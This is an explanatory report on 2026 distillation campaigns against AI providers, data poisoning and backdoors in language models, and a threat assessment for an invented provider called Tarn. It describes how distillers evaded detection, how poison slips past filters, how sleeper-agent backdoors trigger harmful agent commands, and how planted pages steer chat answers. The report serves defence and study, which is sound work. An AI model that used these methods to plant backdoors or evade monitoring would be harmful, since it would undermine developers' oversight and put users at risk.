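In a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, and linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). A Google report on threats to its models, published the same month, described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time, but did not name a company or say how long the campaign had lasted.

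In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What linked the traffic to the company, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and request metadata that led to individual researchers |
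| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The content of individual prompts would not have been enough to reveal the attack. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any customer might send. It became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same skill.

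The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each. If each query had differed from normal by 0.1 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, an average account's queries taken together would have differed by only 2.6 standard deviations. Nearly 5,000 in a million ordinary accounts would exceed that by chance. Linking the accounts was therefore essential, but it did not end the campaigns quickly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

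Anthropic gave no start or end dates, but said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly, but a large group of supposedly unrelated accounts would be unlikely to switch together.

### Larger campaigns in the summer

In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report gave a much higher figure for Alibaba and added several other companies. The table shows the periods for which Anthropic counted exchanges, but the campaigns may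 have lasted longer.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba are hard to compare. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July. That would be about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate, even though Anthropic already knew about the campaign. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

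Alibaba's requests all contained the same fixed instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer, which was an obvious common feature. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of over 800 each. These requests would have made up less than 5% of all traffic if Claude handled more than 60 million requests a day. At 5%, the MMD detector missed about four batches in ten. A provider therefore has to sort its traffic into suspicious groups before this kind of test is much use.

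Moonshot's campaign was harder to spot. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. That volume would not have looked strange for a single account, and neither would the content, since the requests came from people with real tasks. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with selected customers, while Xiaomi replayed stored conversations. These practices also exposed confidential information, because they sent data to an American company from customers who thought they were using a Chinese model.

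Zhipu's behaviour suggests that safeguards can deter a distiller from using one model but push it towards others, including another developer's. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker.

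### What the accusers can show

Anthropic can be surer of some of its claims than others. It has its own records of the exchanges, although outsiders can't check its counts. It has to judge which company was behind the accounts, and its September report gives less detail on this than its February one. It has the least direct view of what happened to the answers afterwards. It says Alibaba used them to train three generations of its Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which may have revealed some of its plans to Anthropic, but Anthropic has not published evidence that would let others confirm that the answers were used for training.

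The US government has supported the accusations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of 23 April that blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese developer. They wrote that the activity had begun by late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They advised watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions used unusually heavily for their price, and individual customers with as much traffic as a large business.

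The advisory is weaker evidence. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and skills that each company supposedly targeted, but give no technical evidence linking the traffic to either company. Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the only distillation case Anthropic reported involving its Fable or Mythos models was Zhipu's attempt on Fable. Readers cannot tell from the advisory whether the agencies had secret information or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

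OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. A pattern in the prompts revealed the campaign. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July, reached 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. OpenAI eventually found related prompts from more than 15,000 users. Users averaged only about four such requests each over the two-day peak, so a limit on requests per account would not have stopped them.

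In one method, the operators got a model to write out encrypted reasoning from another conversation. OpenAI has since blocked this method. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses in systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supports OpenAI's account of how the attack worked.

Detecting an attack doesn't show who was responsible. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity in a distillation attack to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI did not say how often the extraction had succeeded,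 which models the operators had targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accused Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning in similar ways during the same summer. This makes the accusation more credible than if only one company had made it. But the American developers have agreed to share information about distillation, so the two accusations may partly rest on the same evidence.

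### The replies

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. A model can contain real innovations and still have learned from a competitor's answers. Outsiders would need to see Moonshot's training data or the American companies' records to settle the matter.

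Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation against Alibaba for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not responded at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic later accused as well. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate, but objects to false accounts, breaches of its terms and the copying of a competitor's model without permission. Tian's argument does not address these objections.

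Other critics point out that the American developers also trained their models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) questioned how the behaviour in the February accusation differs from standard industry practice. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic argues that this was fair use. The criticism affects how much sympathy the developers deserve, and perhaps what the law should allow, but not whether the campaigns took place or how a provider could detect them.

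### Attacks that leave little to detect

Detecting an attack from query history requires enough queries to reveal a pattern. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions with an average of 41 queries, and Square Attack fooled one image classifier with a median of 11. If each query differed from normal by 0.1 standard deviations, 41 queries taken together would differ by only 0.6 standard deviations. Small classifiers are therefore much harder to protect this way than large language models, which take millions of exchanges to distil on the scale reported in 2026.

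Query history doesn't help either against an attacker who prepares an input on a surrogate model and sends only the finished version. The provider must then recognise the attack from that input alone.

Resellers cause a different problem. Some combine traffic from many customers and remove identifying details, so the provider may see one large account or thousands of unrelated ones. Others save and sell the conversations that pass through their service. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company to collect them. The people who wrote the queries wanted the answers for their own purposes, so analyzing the queries could not have revealed how the answers would later be used. The provider can only look for the resellers and cut off their access.

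## Detecting and removing poisoned training data

A developer can examine training data for as long as it likes before using it, whereas a provider monitoring its interface has to judge queries as they arrive. The developer can check the data at collection, filter it before training, train in a way that limits the effect of poisoned data, and test the finished model. Finding the poisoned data earlier leaves the developer with less work to repeat.

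### Hashes and snapshot timing

Hashes can stop the buyer of a lapsed domain from swapping the images in a dataset. If the maintainer publishes each image's hash beside its web address, anyone who downloads the image later can recompute the hash and discard the image if the hashes differ. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

Checking that each downloaded image is identical to the original file is easy, but it also discards harmless images, because website owners often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of CC-3M with one from 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were exactly the same file, so the check would discard 62% of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to images that look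 alike, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

Six of the ten datasets have since added hashes, but these are useless if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

A hash also can't show that a file was harmless to begin with. If an attacker controlled a domain before the maintainer computed the hash, the attacker's image will pass the check. Similarly, a saved web page that already contained a poisoned comment when it was hashed will pass with the comment intact.

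An attacker can poison a Wikipedia snapshot with an edit that lasts just long enough to be copied. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, attackers could no longer time their edits and would have to keep them in place for up to a day. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues calculate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. This would add little time, since a snapshot of the English edition already takes nearly a day. The calculation assumes that attackers don't use new accounts to restore their edits.

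Wikipedia could also delay the release of each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. The text would be slightly older, and the corrections would have to be merged. Both measures are less effective for articles and languages with few active editors.

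Neither measure works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted originals to compare its pages with and no editors to review them. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a statement only if it appears on many websites. That would stop someone who controls one site, but an attacker who automatically posts comments on thousands of sites could easily meet the condition.

### What filters recognise

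Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly identical to others in the collection. It catches an attacker who publishes the same page a thousand times. It had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, and an attacker can also evade it by having a language model word every copy differently.

Quality classifiers learn to tell well-written text from junk. They work well against poison that looks odd. In *Winter Soldier*, for example, an optimisation program generated the poisoned texts without any attempt to make them look natural, and a standard quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every one as low quality. Anomaly detectors instead learn what normal text in a collection looks like and flag whatever differs most from it.

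None of these filters checks whether a statement is true or what a model will learn from it, so they find nothing unusual in fluent poisoned text on an ordinary subject. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a fine-tuning dataset whose poisoned examples resembled ordinary questions and answers in the same field. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

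Another idea is to detect poisoned examples by their loss during training. If models learn poison more slowly than clean data, the poisoned examples should have a higher loss early in training, and the developer can drop the examples with the highest loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make a model refuse certain requests. Dropping half of the data removed 48% of the poison, which is no better than dropping examples at random. Refusing was easier to learn than answering, so the poisoned examples did not have a higher loss.

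Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the hardest test of filtering in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one language model to be fond of a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable liking for it. The remaining answers looked like plain, concise text, but other models trained on them still came to favour the target.

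The table shows how two filters performed when they knew nothing about the attack. The crude poison contained an unusual inserted word.

| Filter | Crude poison caught | *Phantom Transfer* poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The judge flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. Even when the researchers gave it an exact description of the attack and its target, it caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-4.1 trained on the data left after filtering with that description named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% when the researchers instead removed a tenth of the data at random. Paraphrasing every answer with another model lowered the figure only to 44%, although paraphrasing worked better for some other targets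 and models.

A web attacker would struggle to use this method. Nearly all the experiments used fine-tuning datasets that were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An attacker can't supply 40% of a web crawl by posting comments. The result matters more to a developer that fine-tunes on answers bought or downloaded from someone else, because the developer can't tell whether those answers are safe by reading them.

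### Why a filter can afford false alarms

If 250 documents in a collection of 300 million are poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents discards 225 poisoned documents and about 300,000 clean ones. Only about one discarded document in 1,300 is poisoned, which would be too weak a basis for a provider to ban customers. But a developer can easily spare 0.1% of its text, and could accept a false alarm rate of 1% or more if that helped to catch more poison.

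The share of poisoned documents that the filter catches is therefore the more important figure. The table shows how many of the 250 poisoned documents remain after filtering, and how many an attacker would have to place in the unfiltered data for 250 to remain.

| Poison caught | Left out of 250 | Needed for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 238 | about 263 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
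| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents, so a filter that catches 60% of the poison could defeat an attacker who planned for exactly 250. The attacker can plant more, but at Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 2,500 comments as far as this extra filter would take about 1.9 million attempts, ten times as many as for 250. If the filter catches only 5% of the poison, as with *Phantom Transfer*, the attacker needs only about 5% more attempts.

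Filtering can also remove clean text unevenly. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for collections of images and text, warns that filtering may remove more from some sources than from others. If the 300,000 discarded documents all came from a language with only a million, the model would lose 30% of its training documents in that language. A developer should therefore count what a filter removes from each language and subject, as well as in total.

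### A guarantee by majority vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned data on a classifier without having to detect it. The method divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice, and has the models vote on the answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice using only the example itself. For images, the slice number was the remainder after dividing the sum of the pixel values by the number of models. An attacker who adds an example therefore changes only one slice, which affects at most one vote.

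Suppose 1,000 models classify a message, and 700 vote "spam", 200 vote "advertisement" and 100 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from "spam" to "advertisement", which narrows the lead by two. The number of added examples that cannot change the answer is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The correction t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Here r is 250 or 249, whatever the poisoned examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

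According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger cannot fool the models when none of their training data is poisoned.

The method tolerates more poison on easier tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. For German traffic signs the number was 20, and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was nine. A model can learn digits from a small slice of the data, so many models can vote and most of them agree, but photographs take more examples to learn.

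A later method, Finite Aggregation, improves the guarantee by systematically using each example to train several models. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can beat partitioning by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models need as few examples as possible to learn.

The method doesn't suit large language models. Dividing 11 trillion tokens into 1,000 slices leaves 11 billion tokens for each model, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for about 550 million parameters. Each model would be smaller than the smallest one Souly and colleagues poisoned, and the company would have to run all 1,000 for every answer. Voting is also a poor way to choose a long answer, since two good answers rarely use the same words. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then need a wide voting margin at every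 token, because one changed token can alter everything after it.

The method is more practical for smaller classifiers trained on data from outsiders, such as a spam filter that learns from users' reports. An attacker who submits a few hundred false reports to such a filter could change at most a few hundred votes.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A benchmark tests a model on a fixed list of questions, and a backdoor doesn't affect the score unless one of those questions contains the trigger. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences, so a benchmark with a few thousand questions will almost certainly not contain it.

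In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model learns to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned examples also teach it to agree with the user whenever a certain phrase comes first. A model with a working backdoor repeats the user's mistake nearly every time the phrase is present, but otherwise answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor. Similarly, the poisoned agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) responded to their triggers in more than 94% of tests but lost less than 1% on a general benchmark.

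Malware scanners don't detect backdoors because they look for harmful code in a model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is instead a behaviour stored in the weights.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer can sometimes get the model to reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

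1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often produce whole examples from their poisoned training data, because they have memorised them.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It tries each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt, becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and gives a reply it would otherwise be unlikely to give.
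4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the replies enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. On the four model families used for comparison, the scanner detected more backdoors than two earlier scanners, one of which must be given the planted behaviour.

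Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. But a false alarm matters less here than with most detectors, because the scanner gives the developer a suspected trigger to test.

The scanner's task is easier because it doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful replies. However, an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data made backdoors more precise even though no one intended it.

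The scanner's results apply only partly to poisoned web pages. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on examples in the chat format that the scanner uses as its starting point. A poisoned web page lacks that format, and a model that read the page once among billions may not have memorised it well enough to repeat it.

The scanner is also designed for triggers that are a fixed piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor.

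### Reading the model's internal activations

A developer can watch for signs that a backdoor has become active instead of looking for the trigger in advance. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that simple probes could detect when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave.

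*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a result in which such probes ranked a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one over 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build the probes were unrelated to the trigger.

A probe that scores 99% can still miss many attacks. If its readings for triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts catches only about 58% of triggered ones. A service that handles a million prompts a day would also get 1,000 false alarms. A probe is therefore better suited to choosing which prompts get a second check than to blocking prompts outright.

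Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features. Some of these features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features did suppress the change of language. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, unlike a developer looking for an unknown backdoor.

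Draganov and colleagues also asked their poisoned models directly about their preferences. A judge model flagged the poisoned models in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Direct questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. Petri, a program that conducts longer automated interviews, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

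### Tracing an answer to training documents

After someone notices a suspicious answer, the developer can look for the documents that caused it. The simplest way is to search the training data for the answer's words. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool for models with open training data, does this across trillions of tokens. This can find the source of a repeated false claim, but not of random gibberish, because the gibberish in the answer doesn't appear in the data. In that case, the developer can search for the suspected trigger instead.

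A word search also fails if the poison contains neither the trigger nor the answer, as in *Winter Soldier*. Gradient-based attribution instead estimates how much each training document contributed to the answer. One common version calculates

influence(d, a) ≈ Σ ηₜ g(d, t) · g(a, t), summed over saved versions t of the model

Here g(d, t) is the gradient of the loss on document d, which shows how training on d would move the weights. The gradient for the suspicious answer a is g(a, t), and ηₜ is the learning rate. A large positive result means training on d made the answer more likely, while a negative result means it made the answer less likely.

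Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so calculating one for every document in a web collection takes a huge amount of computing time. In practice, a developer would compress the gradients and start with a smaller set of candidate documents, such as those on the same subject. Even then, a high score doesn't prove that a document is poisoned, because a legitimate article about the same claim may score just as high.

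Researchers are still working out how reliable attribution methods are. *DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing them on language models, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tries to trace a loss of safety back to particular training data. Attribution is most useful when investigators already have a bad answer to explain, and developers can't use it to find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

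### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but a web attacker can't plant them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by making a few changes that nobody would notice, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

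Their first method works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. The firm adds a hidden check to the classifier that reverses its decision if those small details contain a valid signature. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but without the secret key it has no practical way to find one that triggers the backdoor. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help it make new ones either. The backdoor can also survive further training by the bank.

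The guarantee covers only testing through queries, so an expert who inspects the classifier might notice the signature check. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the full model and its training data. The firm trains the classifier correctly on the bank's data but secretly manipulates the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a model without a backdoor, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers two simple kinds of model that don't resemble modern language models.

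In both cases the attacker carries out the training. Someone who plants text on the web controls neither the training code nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Their result is a warning for anyone who uses a model from a supplier they don't trust, but it provides little evidence about the risk from poisoned web pages.

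*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and can teach it to the model only through labelled examples. The paper proves that if 1,000 examples are enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and obtain a working copy of it. The attacker therefore cannot use a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn, because the model could not learn it either.

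In Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the text. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a problem from cryptography.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which a developer lacks before anyone has noticed an attack. It also doesn't cover poisoned text that the attacker has optimised to suit the secret rule. So it shows that one kind of backdoor can't be perfectly hidden, but doesn't provide a way to find it.

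### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data is the easiest remedy, but it weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor only slowly. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. One of these, training the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

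Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who knows the trigger can counter a backdoor much more effectively by training the model on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. The developer should then test variations of the trigger, since similar phrases may still activate the backdoor.

Developers can try to remove an unknown backdoor in several ways. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave properly despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in the models tested, a targeted version of this method improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. Other researchers prune the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a known backdoor alongside the unknown one, then removes both by using the internal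 mechanisms they share. A developer who never finds the trigger can't directly test whether any of these methods has worked.

Retraining without the poisoned documents is the only method that removes their influence entirely, and it takes as much computation as the original training. Going back to an earlier saved version of the model hardly helps, because if 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the data, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the training.

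Retraining also works only if the developer has found the poison, because a new model trained on the same data will learn the same backdoor. A developer who knows the trigger can correct the current model immediately with targeted training, and can delete the documents that contain the trigger before training the next model.

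## Assessing one system for both routes

Tarn, an invented company, trains one large language model a year and sells access to it. Its training collection holds 2 trillion tokens in 2 billion documents. The documents, including any comments on the pages, all come from Common Crawl and have passed the filters published with Dolma 3. Tarn uses pages saved up to the end of March, pretrains from April to June, post-trains in July and August, and releases the model in September. It then keeps the filtered text but deletes the saved pages and their addresses.

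Tarn's customers use either a chat page that can search the web or a programming interface that returns text without scores. Some build agents on the interface. Tarn suspends an account after seven blocked requests. It never trains on customers' conversations, so nobody can poison the model through ratings. An assessor has to judge how exposed Tarn is to three attackers.

### One forbidden answer today

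The first attacker wants an answer today to one question that the model's safeguards should block. Only the interface is fast enough, because a planted comment would take months to affect the model. The attacker could put instructions on a web page and ask the chat to read it, but that is only an indirect way to enter a prompt. Tarn's safeguards therefore have to screen fetched pages as well as typed text.

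The assessor can estimate the attacker's effort from earlier measurements. Suppose Tarn's testers need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, about as long as the AI Security Institute's experts needed for the better protected of two models. Anthropic's testers made about 116 attempts an hour, and at that rate an attacker would make roughly 800 attempts in seven hours. If Tarn blocks half of them, the attacker would use up nearly 60 accounts.

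That is probably too high for this attacker, who needs one answer rather than a method that works on most questions. It is far too high for someone who copies a published jailbreak. Tarn should therefore also measure how many published jailbreaks work on its model and how long it takes to block a new one. The attacker may go to a competitor with weaker safeguards, which reduces the risk to Tarn but not to the public.

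### A product recommendation for every user

The second attacker sells bicycle helmets and wants the model to recommend them to everyone. The attacker's prompts affect only their own conversation, so they have to use the web instead. A web page can influence the model's answers if the chat finds it in a search or Tarn trains on it.

The attacker is more likely to rely on search. They can publish a flattering comparison of helmets, wait a day or two, and ask the chat which helmet to buy. If the chat doesn't use the page, they can revise it and try again.

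Influencing the training would take much more work and might achieve little, because post-training removed most of the planted preference from Graf and colleagues' largest model. To match the lowest poison rate they tested, the attacker would need about 300 million attempts to get 400,000 comments into Tarn's collection. If the number of comments matters rather than their share of the data, nearly 8 million attempts would be enough. Nobody has shown which figure applies to a planted preference.

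The attacker can use the same page for both routes, because a page that the chat finds this week may still be online when the next crawl saves it. The assessor should ask the chat about helmets many times with search on and off, and do the same for a similar brand that nobody is promoting. If the answers favour the attacker's helmet only when search is on, Tarn can probably fix the problem by excluding the page from its search results.

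### Agents that misbehave next year

The third attacker wants agents built on Tarn's model to run a harmful command months from now. Data poisoning suits this goal best, because every customer's agent would inherit the behaviour from the poisoned model. If the trigger occurs naturally, like the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker wouldn't have to do anything to activate it. Hiding instructions on a web page would take less work and could be done at the last moment, but it would affect only agents that read that page.

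An attacker who can only post comments would probably fail. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiment, and using 250 had no effect. Getting 500,000 comments into Tarn's collection would take about 370 million attempts, of which nearly 13 million would be posted. Someone who owns many websites that crawlers already visit is a more serious threat, since they can publish whole pages without a moderator's approval.

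The assessor should rate this attack as unlikely but expensive, since Tarn might have to withdraw the model and retrain it. Tarn should start recording the address and crawl date of every document now, because it may be unable to reconstruct them after an incident. It should also make agents ask for confirmation before running risky commands. This limits the damage whether a command comes from a backdoor or from a page the agent has just read.

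### The routes compared

The table includes pages read at answer time because the second attacker is likely to use them.

| | Interface-only attack | Data poisoning through the web | Planted page read at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An account with the provider | Any page that a crawler saves | Any page that the search finds |
| Knowledge | None to begin with; scores or a surrogate model help | Published filters help; the cut-off date is usually secret | How the search ranks pages |
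| Cost | Minutes to many hours of skilled work for a jailbreak | About 187,000 attempts for 250 documents; probably far more for complex behaviour | As little as one page if competition is weak |
| Delay | Seconds per attempt | Months, sometimes more than a year | Hours to days |
| Feedback to the attacker | After every query | None from the target until release | As soon as the search finds the page |
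| Users affected | The attacker, plus anyone who reuses the method | Everyone, or everyone whose input contains the trigger | Everyone whose question brings up the page |
| Persistence | The effect ends with the session; the method works until blocked | Until the developer corrects or replaces the model | Until the page drops out of the search results |
| Traces left | Queries, account and payment details | Text on many sites, in crawl archives and in the training data | The page and a record of the search |
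| Who holds the traces | The provider | Site owners, crawl archives, and the developer if it keeps its data | The site owner, and the provider if it logs fetched pages |
| Repair | Block the method and suspend the account | Find the poison, then retrain or train against the trigger | Exclude the page |

### Fast feedback or no account

An interface attacker can test an idea immediately and correct it a minute later, but Tarn can log every attempt. A web poisoner needs no account with Tarn and doesn't appear in its query logs, but has to wait and can't test the attack on the target.

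The wait depends on a date the attacker doesn't know. A comment that the crawler saves in February can affect users in September, seven months later. If the crawler first saves it in April, it misses Tarn's cut-off and can't affect users until the following September, 17 months later. The attacker can only post early and hope nobody deletes the comment.

Poisoners can practise on published filters and on a small surrogate model, but they can't learn from either what Tarn's own post-training will remove. After the release they can test the trigger on the real model, but this requires an account and leaves the trigger in Tarn's logs, though Tarn would still have to notice one strange prompt among millions.

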